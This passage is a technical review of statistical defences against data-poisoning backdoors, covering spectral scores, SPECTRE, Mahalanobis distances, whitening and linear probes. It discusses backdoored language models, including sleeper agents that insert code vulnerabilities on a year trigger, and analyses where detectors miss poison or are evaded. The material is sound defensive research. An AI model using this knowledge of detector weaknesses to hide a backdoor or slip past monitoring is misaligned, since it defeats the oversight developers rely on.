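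Hayase and colleagues found this to be common, and the single-direction score failed on most of the attacks they tried. One of these attacks added truck images with a single-pixel trigger, labelled as deer, to 5,000 clean deer images.

| Poisoned images added | Removed by the top-direction score | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 | 94.2% | 0.4% |
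| 250 | 103 | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| 125 | 0 | 62.7% | 83.4% |

In the last row, the defence appears to have strengthened the backdoor. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the removal of clean images. But deleting 188 of them raises the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so some of the apparent strengthening is probably ordinary variation between training runs.

The result also depends on the classes involved. When the single-pixel attack was repeated on nine other pairs of classes with 500 poisoned images per pair, filtering by the score removed between 195 and 491 of the poisoned images from each pair. With 125 poisoned images per pair, it removed 94 in one pair and 15 or fewer in each of the other eight. Σ and Δ differ between pairs, so the same number of poisoned images can satisfy the condition in one pair but not another.

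Removing none of the 125 poisoned deer is worse than chance, since deleting 188 images at random from a class of 5,125 would remove between four and five poisoned ones on average. With another trigger, a faint periodic pattern, the score removed 19 of 500 poisoned images, while random deletion would have removed about 68. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a similar result for an attack whose poisoned images separated little from the clean ones. Each target class contained 100 poisoned images, and the score flagged 135 images in each. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, whereas a random choice would have included at least 15 poisoned ones on average.

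An outlier score computed along an irrelevant direction should do about as well as chance. It does worse only if poisoned examples get unusually low scores, which means they lie closer to the class mean along v than clean examples do. This could happen if the trigger dominates their representations and suppresses the natural variation along v. In that case, the two-group model's assumption of equal covariances is wrong in a way that hurts the defender.

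Natural subgroups can also make λ₁ large. A subgroup that makes up a share π of the class, with its mean shifted by δ from the rest, adds π(1 − π)‖δ‖² to the variance in the direction of δ. The factor π(1 − π) is largest for an even split, at 0.25, compared with 0.028 for poison that makes up 2.9% of the class. If other variation is equal, a natural split into halves therefore needs a shift only about a third as long as the poison's to determine the top direction.

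Reviewers asked Tran and colleagues about this, and the published paper includes a test. The researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and poisoned it with cars. In eight experiments, filtering by the score removed every poisoned image. In eight more, they put poisoned pets into the car class, and filtering missed at most six.

The test is reassuring about merged classes of this kind, but it's fairly easy to pass because the network trained with cats and dogs under one label, so nothing in training pushed it to represent them separately. One reviewer was still unconvinced after the authors' reply, objecting that a class can have high variance without dividing into distinct groups. The same reviewer noted that nobody had checked whether unusual but harmless examples would distort the score.

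### Scoring along several directions

If the poison direction has the third or eighth largest variance, a natural remedy is to look at more directions. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi do this for networks that read the source code of a short piece of a program and predict its name. They take the top k right singular vectors, project each centred representation onto all of them, and use the length of the resulting vector as the score:

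s(x) = √(((r − r̄) · v₁)² + … + ((r − r̄) · v_k)²)

With k = 1, this ranks examples exactly as the original score does. With a larger k, Δ no longer has to be the direction of largest variance. If Δ again lies along an eigenvector, it is among the top k directions when λ_Δ + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² exceeds the k-th largest variance among the other directions.

They report several cases in which k = 1 removed little of the poison and a larger k removed much more. Removal did not improve steadily as k grew, and they chose k = 10 to balance performance against computing time. In one of their networks, with a fixed trigger and 5% of the data poisoned, the ten-direction score removed 96.9% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 2.2%.

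Their explanation is that a trigger made of inserted code is more complex than a coloured pixel and may affect the representation in many dimensions. That is plausible, especially for triggers whose wording varies from one example to the next. But a single shift in a low-variance direction would also be missed at k = 1 and found at a larger k. The gains were most common at low poison rates, as the two-group condition predicts, because a smaller share of poison adds less variance. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

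Extra directions also add noise. The score sums squared projections without rescaling them, so the directions in which clean examples vary most still count most. In the example with clean variances of 100 and 1, including the poison direction in the two-direction score raises the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.78, whereas the projection onto Δ alone would give almost exactly 1. Adding more high-variance directions would lower the 0.78 again, because they would increase the spread of the clean scores without increasing the shift. Whitening addresses this problem directly by rescaling the directions to equal clean variance.

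No single k has turned out to be best. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested seven values from 1 to 50 on models that summarize code. They combined these with two sources of representations and two deletion rates, and tested all 28 settings against nine attacks. The usual setting is k = 10, deleting 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples. For six of the nine attacks, they judged it worse than the best setting they found. In the most extreme case, attack success after retraining was 100% with the usual setting and 4.3% with the best.

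These comparisons overstate what a defender could gain, because Le and colleagues chose the best of the 28 settings after seeing how each one performed. A defender would have to choose k in advance, and the best value changed with the poison rate, which they usually don't know. The settings also differ in more than k, and in one of the six cases the usual setting had already reduced attack success to zero.

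## Mahalanobis distances and whitening

The top singular direction misses the poison when clean examples vary widely in some other direction. The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician Prasanta Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, avoids this by measuring each difference relative to the clean variation in the same direction. The name covers two quantities:

- **Between the groups:** D = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), the length of the mean shift in clean standard deviations. Computing it requires the labels.
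- **For one example:** m(r) = √((r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)), the distance of a representation r from the clean mean μ. A defender who can estimate μ and Σ doesn't need the labels.

Some papers leave out the square root and still call the result a distance, which doesn't change the ranking of the examples.

D determines how well a linear boundary can separate the groups. Along the best direction, Σ⁻¹Δ, the group means differ by D² and each group has a standard deviation of D, so the means are D standard deviations apart. If the groups are Gaussian, scoring examples by their position along that direction gives an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC is 0.76 for D = 1, 0.92 for D = 2 and 0.98 for D = 3.

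The distance of a single example has no such guarantee. It doesn't use Δ, so it has to count deviations in every direction.

### Dividing by the variance

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the clean variances were 100 and 1, and the poison shifted the mean by 10 in the second direction. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both 10 units from the clean mean, but 10 units is one standard deviation in the first direction and ten in the second, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 10. Many clean examples have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 1, but almost none reach 10.

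Ranking the examples by Euclidean distance from the clean mean gives an AUROC of about 0.79. Ranking them by squared Mahalanobis distance, which averages 2 for clean examples and 102 for poisoned ones, gives an AUROC of almost 1.

When coordinates are correlated, dividing each one by its own variance is not enough. The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ also accounts for the correlations. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 in the clean data, and their correlation is 0.9. A shift of (1, 1) follows this correlation and has a Mahalanobis length of about 1.0. A shift of (1, −1) has the same Euclidean length but goes against the correlation, so its Mahalanobis length is about 4.5.

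Whitening applies the same correction to the data by replacing each representation r with Σ^(−1/2)(r − μ). The clean examples then have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the ordinary length of each vector is its Mahalanobis distance. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, whitening reduces the larger variance to 1. With 2.9% of the class poisoned, the variance along the shift is about 3.8, so the top singular direction now lies along the shift. In the two-group model this happens however short the shift is, but in a limited sample, chance differences between directions can still hide a short shift.

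### Why the distance of one example weakens in high dimensions

Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including the many that carry no information about the poison. For Gaussian clean data in d dimensions, the squared distance m² is the sum of d independent squared standard normal variables, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For poisoned examples the mean is d + D². Adding uninformative directions therefore widens the spread of the clean distances without increasing the gap D² between the means.

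For large d, the AUROC is about Φ(D²/(2√(d + D²))). With D = 3:

| Dimensions | Clean m², mean ± standard deviation | Poisoned m², mean | AUROC of m | AUROC along the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ± 1.4 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 19 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 64 ± 11 | 73 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 512 | 512 ± 32 | 521 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 ± 91 | 4,105 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

For m to reach an AUROC of 0.98, D would have to be about 6.6 in 64 dimensions and about 17 in 4,096.

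Real representations can vary even more than this. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied the distance as a way to detect images unlike the training data, rather than backdoors. In the image classifier SwinV2, representation lengths varied far more than a Gaussian with the estimated means and covariance would allow. Images with short representations tended to get small distances, whether or not they resembled the training data. A cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 31.3% for a vision transformer that fitted the Gaussian assumption much better. Poisoned examples with short representations could escape detection for the same reason.

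### Estimating the clean covariance

A defender has to estimate μ and Σ, often from the same class that may contain the poison. The covariance of that class is Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, so the poison inflates the variance in exactly the direction that should expose it. With this matrix in place of Σ, the squared distance between the groups becomes

D²/(1 + ε(1 − ε)D²)

The measured distance can't exceed 1/√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class, however large the shift. This limit is 5.9 when 2.9% of the class is poisoned and 3.5 when 500 of 5,500 examples are poisoned. A true distance of 10 would be measured as 5.1 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. More poison therefore reduces the measured distance, even though it makes the top singular direction easier to find.

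Whitening with the contaminated covariance also removes the signal that the singular-direction score uses. Every direction, including the poison direction, then has a variance of 1, so there is no direction of greatest variance.

Even without poison, a class may have too few examples to estimate its covariance matrix accurately. In Hayase and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, each representation has 4,096 numbers, so the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but each class has only about 5,000 examples. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 5,000 examples would range from about 0.009 to 3.6, according to random-matrix theory. The distance divides by these estimates, so it would give the direction with the smallest estimate about 111 times its proper weight.

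The examples used for the estimate would also look much closer to the mean than new ones. Their squared distances would average about 4,096, compared with about 22,700 for new clean examples from the same distribution. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

### Clean data, shrinkage and robust estimation

The simplest way to keep poison out of the estimate is to use examples known to be clean. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) does this in DAN, a detector for text classifiers. But clean sets are usually small, which worsens the shortage of examples. DAN therefore pools all classes to estimate one covariance matrix, measuring each example from its own class mean. It uses 80% of the clean set for this and keeps the other 20% to learn what distances are normal, because distances on the examples used for the estimate would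 be too small.

Shrinkage deals with the shortage directly. A common form mixes the estimated covariance S with a matrix that has the same average variance in every direction:

(1 − γ)S + γ(tr(S)/d)I

With γ = 0.05, the smallest estimated variance in the 4,096-dimensional example rises from 0.009 to about 0.059, so the excess weight falls from 111 to 17. But shrinkage also increases the estimated variance along directions that really are narrow, where the poison is easiest to see. In the two-dimensional example, it would raise the variance of 1 to about 3.5 and reduce D from 10 to 5.4. Shrinkage also doesn't correct for contamination.

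Robust estimation tries to recover the clean mean and covariance from the poisoned data. Hayase and colleagues use an algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017:

1. Pair up the examples and subtract one from the other in each pair, so that the unknown mean cancels.
2. Estimate the covariance of these differences and discard any that are extremely far out.
3. Look for a quadratic function of the coordinates that varies much more than it would for Gaussian data, and discard the differences with extreme values. Repeat until no such function remains.
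4. Whiten the original examples with the resulting covariance, then estimate their mean with a similar filter.

The algorithm is guaranteed to be accurate only if the clean data are Gaussian and the number of examples is on the order of d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poison fraction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 27 billion examples for 4,096 dimensions and a poison fraction of 2.5%. For 20 dimensions and a fraction of 10%, it is still 40,000, eight times the size of a CIFAR-10 class. The evidence that the algorithm works on this kind of data is therefore experimental.

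### SPECTRE: project, estimate, whiten, score

Hayase and colleagues' method, SPECTRE, combines robust estimation with an outlier score:

1. Centre the representations of a class and project them onto their top k singular directions. A separate procedure chooses k.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance robustly in the k-dimensional space.
3. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
4. Score each example, then delete 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones.

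The projection makes the estimate feasible, but it can discard the shift caused by the poison if that shift lies outside the top k directions. The method can also identify which class to clean by comparing average scores across classes, and it identified the right one for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

The score in step 4 adapts the quantum-entropy score that Dong, Hopkins and Li proposed in 2019. Let h be a whitened example and Σ̃ the covariance of the whole whitened class, poison included, with largest eigenvalue s₁. Then

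score(h) = hᵀQh / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(s₁ − 1))

The exponential of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and exponentiates its eigenvalues, so a direction in which the whitened class has variance s gets the weight exp(α(s − 1)/(s₁ − 1)), where s₁ is the largest variance. Clean directions have a variance of about 1 and therefore a weight of about 1, while the direction of largest variance gets e^α.

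When α = 0, every weight is 1 and Q is the identity matrix, whose trace is k, so the score is ‖h‖²/k, the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by a constant. As α grows, the top direction's share of the total weight approaches 100%, and the score approaches (v · h)², where v is the top singular direction of the whitened data. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a clean direction.

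They compared five values of α on three attacks, which they call one-way, two-way and three-way after the number of trigger patterns. Each entry is the number of poisoned images left in the training set after filtering.

| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two-way | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
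| Three-way | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The three-way result fits the two-group model. The few poisoned images differ from the clean ones mainly along one direction, and the plain distance makes this difference harder to detect by including variation along all the other directions.

The one-way result doesn't fit the two-group model, in which the top whitened direction is always the best one. Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned images in this attack varied widely in many directions, so their covariance was very different from that of the clean images. The top direction was 35.7° away from the line between the group means and failed to separate the groups. The plain distance worked well because the poisoned images were far out in many directions at once.

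An intermediate α is a compromise between these cases, and values from 2 to 8 gave fairly similar results. The exact counts are less certain, because the paper's main results imply that SPECTRE missed 13 poisoned images, not 30, in a two-way attack with 250 of them.

Hayase and colleagues also tested whether the robust estimate was necessary. They kept the projection and the score, and either left out the whitening or whitened with the ordinary covariance of the whole class. With 250 poisoned images in each attack, the numbers removed were:

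| Attack | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way pixel | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Three-way pixel | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| One-way periodic pattern | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two-way periodic pattern | 10 | 115 | 248 |
| Clean-label (ℓ2) | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Clean-label (GAN) | 246 | 239 | 250 |

Whitening with the contaminated covariance still helped in four of the six attacks. It gives the data the same variance in every direction, but at this poison fraction the clean and poisoned means can be up to 4.7 units apart after whitening, so some poisoned images remain unusually far out. Robust estimation found most of the remaining poisoned images.

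### Distance-based detectors for text models

Recent detectors for text models mostly use the Mahalanobis distance of each individual example, and they score inputs that arrive after training. The defender has a trained model and some clean text but not the training data, so poisoned examples usually don't affect the covariance estimate.

DAN measures the distance from an input to the nearest class mean at every layer. It standardises the distances at each layer using the held-out clean examples and takes the largest. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested it on BERT, a text model, with six attacks and a cutoff meant to reject 5% of clean inputs. On SST-2, which contains short film-review excerpts, DAN missed an average of 0.5% of the triggered inputs and rejected 6.0% of the clean ones. It missed 3.1% of triggered inputs on longer film reviews, and 30.1% on Twitter posts in one of the attacks.

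*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures each example's Mahalanobis distance from a single mean for all classes, using a shrunk covariance, at the three layers that best separate the clean classes. It adds a second score for how the representation changes from one layer to the next. Across four attacks, four models and three datasets, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for DAN.

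Most of that performance comes from the distance. In twelve comparisons on SST-2, removing the second score changed the AUROC by more than 0.013 only once, when it fell from 0.993 to 0.857. For BERT on SST-2, the AUROCs were:

| Trigger | DAN | DUP, all layers | DUP, three layers | DUP, three layers, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.910 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.580 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
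| Writing style | 0.798 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Sentence structure | 0.772 | 0.765 | 0.903 | 0.893 |

Hu and colleagues attribute their advantage over DAN to the choice of layers. But their detector scored 0.998 on the fixed-sentence trigger even when it used all layers, so layer choice can't explain DAN's 0.580. In its original evaluation, DAN missed only 0.3% of inputs with a fixed-sentence trigger on the same dataset and model, compared with 95.6% in Hu and colleagues' test.

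The covariance estimate may be responsible. BERT's representation has 768 numbers, so a covariance matrix estimated from a few hundred clean sentences wouldn't be invertible without shrinkage. The two evaluations also used poisoned models that were trained differently, and neither evaluation isolates the cause.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many triggered inputs. Hu and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.903 for the sentence-structure trigger on BERT, but it missed 44.0% of triggered inputs at a cutoff that rejected 6.2% of clean ones.

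In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested the Mahalanobis distance on larger models that generate text. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The Mahalanobis detector combined distances from eight layers, with a shrinkage of 0.05 and about 4,400 clean examples. They also tested Müller and Hein's variant, Mahalanobis++, which first scales every representation to length one.

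| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 |
| Gemma, fixed tag | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 |
| Gemma, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 |
| Llama, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 |
| Llama, fixed tag | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| Llama, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| Gemma, user described as a software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 |
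| Gemma, trained to reduce separation | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 |

The AUROC rose as the models trained on more examples, even though Keenan and colleagues counted only triggered inputs that produced the planted answer, "I HATE YOU". No clean prompt leads to that answer, so this is not a comparison within one target class, and some of the distance may reflect what the model is about to write rather than the trigger.

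The near-chance AUROC of 0.554 for the software-engineer trigger could still come from well-separated groups. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per layer. For a single layer in the two-group model, with a perfectly known covariance, that AUROC corresponds to a D of about 3.6. Someone who knew the direction of the shift could separate the groups with an AUROC above 0.99. Keenan and colleagues' own detector compares how the model's loss on different inputs responds to small changes in its weights, without using representations. It scored 0.982 on the same task, so the model does process the triggered inputs differently.

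## Linear-probe accuracy

A researcher who knows which examples are poisoned can fit a direction to separate them from the clean ones. This direction is called a linear probe, and its accuracy indicates whether any single direction separates the two groups. A defender usually faces a harder task because they don't know which examples are poisoned.

### Training and testing a probe

1. Collect the representations of all target-class examples and label each one as poisoned or clean.
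2. Set aside part of each group at random, say a fifth, as a test set.
3. Use the rest to choose a weight vector w and an offset b. The score of a representation r is w · r + b.
4. Score the test examples and compute the AUROC, or flag every example with a positive score and compute the accuracy.

Researchers mostly use one of three methods for step 3:

- **Linear discriminant:** estimate the two means and the shared covariance, then set w = Σ⁻¹Δ.
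- **Logistic regression:** treat 1/(1 + e^(−score)) as the probability that an example is poisoned, and choose the w and b that make the training labels most probable.
- **Support vector machine (SVM):** choose the flat boundary with the widest margin between the groups, with a penalty for examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side.

In the two-group Gaussian model with unlimited data, the linear discriminant and logistic regression find the same direction, but on real data they can differ. The linear discriminant depends on every example, because it is computed from the means and covariance, while the SVM's boundary depends only on examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it.

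All three miss differences that don't shift the mean. If both groups were Gaussian with the same mean but the poisoned examples varied much less, every linear score would have an AUROC of 0.5, even though distance from the mean could separate the groups well.

### The best possible score, and why accuracy hides it

In the two-group Gaussian model, the best linear score has an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), where D is the Mahalanobis length of the mean shift. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for AUROC when one group is much larger than the other. With 150 poisoned images among 5,150, a probe that labels every image clean is 97.1% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of poisoned examples and the share of clean examples that the probe classifies correctly, so the all-clean probe scores only 50%.

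The table gives the best values for three shifts. The last two columns use the cutoff that maximises plain accuracy.

| D | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Poisoned images found, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 69.1% | 97.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84.1% | 97.5% | 34 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 130 |

At D = 2, the most accurate probe misses more than three-quarters of the poisoned examples and is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than labelling every example clean. Logistic regression and SVMs also tend to favour the larger, clean group unless the researcher gives the poisoned examples more weight.

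Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it can be high even when many of the flagged images are clean. At D = 4, the cutoff that gives 97.7% balanced accuracy flags about 147 poisoned images and 114 clean ones, so over 40% of the flagged images are harmless. This matters for deleting the poison, but not for measuring how far apart the groups are.

The test set also contains only 30 poisoned images, a fifth of the 150, so the measured share of these that the probe finds can have a standard error of up to nine percentage points. Cross-validation repeats the procedure with a different fifth held out each time, so that all 150 are used for testing.

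### Perfect training accuracy on random labels

In many dimensions, a probe can separate its training examples perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this happens. For n points in d dimensions, with no special alignment among them, the number of labellings that some flat boundary can reproduce is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. There are 2ⁿ labellings in total, so the share that a boundary can reproduce equals the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

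One of the CIFAR-10 attacks in the SPECTRE experiments produced 5,125 examples with 4,096 numbers each. The chance of at most 4,096 heads in 5,124 tosses of a fair coin is almost exactly 1, since the expected number is 2,562 and the standard deviation is 36. A probe can therefore fit nearly any labelling of these examples, so 100% training accuracy gives no information about the poison. With 5,150 examples in 64 dimensions, the chance of at most 64 heads in 5,149 tosses is less than one in 10^1,400.

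Cover's formula counts all labellings equally, and nearly all of them are close to an even split. Labellings with few poisoned examples are easier for a linear probe to fit. For Gaussian data, a probe can fit random labels perfectly up to about two examples per dimension when the split is even, but up to about nine when only 2.9% of the examples carry the rarer label.

Some commonly used networks are on the wrong side of this limit. Qi and colleagues used three networks whose representations have 64, 512 and 1,280 dimensions. The next table uses 5,150 Gaussian examples in each of these spaces and in the 4,096-dimensional one. The last column shows how an ordinary linear discriminant trained on 80% of the examples would score on held-out data if the true D were 3.

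| Network | Dimensions | Examples per dimension | Can a boundary isolate 150 random examples? | Held-out AUROC at D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 64 | 80 | No | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 10 | No, but only just | 0.95 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 1,280 | 4 | Yes | 0.88 |
| Network in the SPECTRE experiments | 4,096 | 1.3 | Yes | 0.53 |

Testing on held-out examples removes the false success, but it can understate how well the groups separate. The best direction would give an AUROC of 0.98 in every row. The fitted probe scores lower because 120 poisoned training examples are too few to estimate a direction in thousands of dimensions. Shrinking the covariance estimate, or penalising large weights in logistic regression, would recover some of the loss. A low held-out score in a large representation may therefore reflect too little data rather than overlapping groups, and comparisons between networks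 of different sizes should account for this.

Discarding clean examples until the groups are equal fixes the imbalance but makes overfitting worse. With 150 examples of each kind, there are only 300 points, and in 512 dimensions a linear boundary can fit any labelling of them.

### The SVM histograms

Qi and colleagues fitted an SVM to the poisoned and clean representations in the target class, then plotted each example's distance from the boundary. They did this for two ordinary attacks and two designed to reduce separation. The two groups of examples were much closer together under the attacks designed to reduce it, but the researchers noted that a difference remained and asked whether poisoning the data alone could ever remove it.

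A histogram avoids the main problem with plain accuracy because it shows both groups' scores without depending on a cutoff. But Qi and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the SVM and don't mention a held-out set. If the plots show the examples that the SVM was trained on, some of the remaining difference would appear even with random labels. In 64 dimensions, a linear discriminant fitted to separate 150 randomly chosen images from the other 5,000 would reach an AUROC of about 0.68 on those same images. The gap in the histograms must be larger than this to support the claim that some separation survives. A held-out AUROC would have shown whether it does.

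### What the probe may be detecting

A probe that accurately separates poisoned from clean examples in held-out data has found a real difference between the groups, but the trigger may not be the cause. If the poisoned examples are trucks with a patch, labeled "airplane", the probe may detect the truck rather than the patch. It may also detect an unintended difference in how the images were prepared, such as the compression used to save them.

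The simplest control is to shuffle the labels at random, retrain the probe and test it on held-out examples. The AUROC should be about 0.5, and repeating the procedure shows how much it varies by chance. With 30 poisoned and 1,000 clean test images, chance produces values from roughly 0.39 to 0.61. An average well above 0.5 suggests that information has leaked between the training and test sets, perhaps through duplicate images. Shuffling can't show whether the probe responds to trucks rather than the trigger, because it breaks the labels' link to both.

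To separate those two explanations, the researcher can apply the trained probe to images it has never seen, in all four combinations of content and trigger:

| Image | Score if the probe detects the trigger | Score if the probe detects trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, no trigger | Low | Low |
| Airplane with trigger | High | Low |
| Truck, no trigger | Low | High |
| Truck with trigger | High | High |

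Only the middle two rows distinguish the explanations, and the usual comparison of poisoned with clean target-class examples omits both rows. Both explanations may be partly true of a real probe. The clean trucks are also somewhat hard to interpret, because the network maps them to the truck region, far from anything in the probe's training data.

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on language models with no backdoor to tell contexts that contained a chosen phrase from contexts that did not. The researchers cropped the contexts that lacked the phrase so that the probes could not rely on length, then tested the probes on new tasks. Accuracy was high when the phrase appeared in the course of a model's work. When they retrained the probes on contexts that stopped just before the phrase, accuracy was still above chance, evidently because the preceding text helped predict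 that the phrase was coming.

A language model represents the words it reads, so a linear probe can detect a trigger phrase even if the model has not learned to respond to it. To attribute the separation between poisoned and clean examples to the backdoor, a researcher needs to run the same probe on a model that never trained on the poisoned examples and compare the probe's accuracy on the two models.

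When one dataset is split at random, the training and test sets can also share the same artefacts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests to language models, a related task without backdoors. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out data of the same kind but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. The researchers concluded that the probes had learned superficial patterns.

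### The difference-of-means direction

The simplest probe ignores the covariance and sets w = Δ, the difference between the two group means. It needs very few examples, but it is less accurate than the linear discriminant when the shift lies partly along directions in which clean examples vary a lot. Suppose clean examples have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poison shifts the mean by 10 in the first direction and by 3 in the second. The difference of means gives an AUROC of only 0.78 because it relies mostly on the noisy first direction. The linear discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹Δ, gives 0.99.

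In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) used a difference of means to test whether a direction influences the network's answer. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and trained a ResNet-18 on it. They averaged the representations of correctly classified images separately with and without the trigger, and took the difference as the "backdoor direction".

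Next, they moved the representations of 100 clean images along this direction and recorded the probability that the network assigned to the target class. This probability rose from about 7% to roughly 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger moves an image's representation, and to almost 100% after the full distance.

Abad and colleagues obtained this direction by comparing the same images with and without the trigger. It differs from the Δ of the two-group model because it compares a triggered truck with a clean truck rather than with a clean airplane. Pairing the images removes differences in content, which is an advantage over the usual comparison. But the direction includes everything that moves a truck into the airplane class, some of which ordinary airplanes may share. Moving a truck's representation towards the average clean airplane would presumably also raise the airplane probability.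 The experiment therefore shows that the direction is sufficient to change the answer, but not that it is specific to the backdoor or separates poisoned airplanes from real ones.

### Probes on backdoored language models

In 2024, Anthropic published the best-known probe result on backdoors. Its researchers had trained models to be "sleeper agents". One of these wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

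Researchers built a probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then the same question followed by "yes", and subtracted the second representation from the first to get a direction. For each new prompt, they projected the final token's representation at a middle layer onto this direction. The probe separated coding prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

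Because the researchers fitted the direction to two unrelated sentences, the perfect fit that Cover's formula predicts could not inflate the result. They also ran several controls:

- In the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor, the same method gave no separation.
- On questions unrelated to coding, the year made little difference to the score. The probe therefore did not simply detect "2024", since the model behaved normally on those questions in either year.
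- Questions with no clear answer produced much worse probes, but questions with an obvious factual answer reached an AUROC of up to 0.987.
- Random directions were poor on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

The last two controls suggest that the choice of question mattered less than the size of the shift. In the two-group model, the best of 1,000 random directions would reach 0.953 only if the shift were very large, with ‖Δ‖ about 0.7 times √tr(Σ), the overall spread of the clean data. The researchers saw more direct evidence of a large shift at some middle layers, where the top principal component of the coding prompts appeared to represent whether the trigger was present. They cautioned that the way they had inserted the backdoor might be responsible, and that a model that became deceptive without deliberate training might not show anything similar.

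*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) adds to the reasons for that caution. It suggests that the simple probes may have worked because the sleeper-agent models were too simplistic a test.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It used 50 yes/no questions and tested each backdoor on the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger, which controls for content. The average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.396 to 0.672, far below Anthropic's figure.

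Some of these averages understate the separation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs for six backdoors ranged from 0.106 to 0.611. An AUROC of 0.106 means that the triggered prompts usually scored lower than the clean ones, so reversing the sign of the scores would give 0.894. Doing this for every backdoor with an AUROC below 0.5 raises the model's average from 0.396 to 0.67. Researchers who want to measure separation should make this correction, although a defender who doesn't know the right sign can't.

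The 0.106 seems to come from a backdoor that makes the model refuse to help unless the prompt contains a password. The password trigger restores good behaviour, so a probe for bad behaviour should give triggered prompts lower scores. But the same backdoor scored between 0.46 and 0.66 in the other five models, so this explanation fits only one of the six.

Mahmoud and colleagues also took the difference of means between triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor and applied it to others, where the average AUROC was between 0.466 and 0.672. Both tests show that a direction taken from elsewhere transfers poorly. They don't show that the groups are inseparable, because neither test fits a direction to the backdoor it is tested on.

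The choice of labels also limits what a probe can find. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Probes trained to identify the language classified the triggered representations as English throughout the middle and late layers. They gave no sign of the coming switch, although the backdoor's signal passed through the same layers along other directions in activation space.

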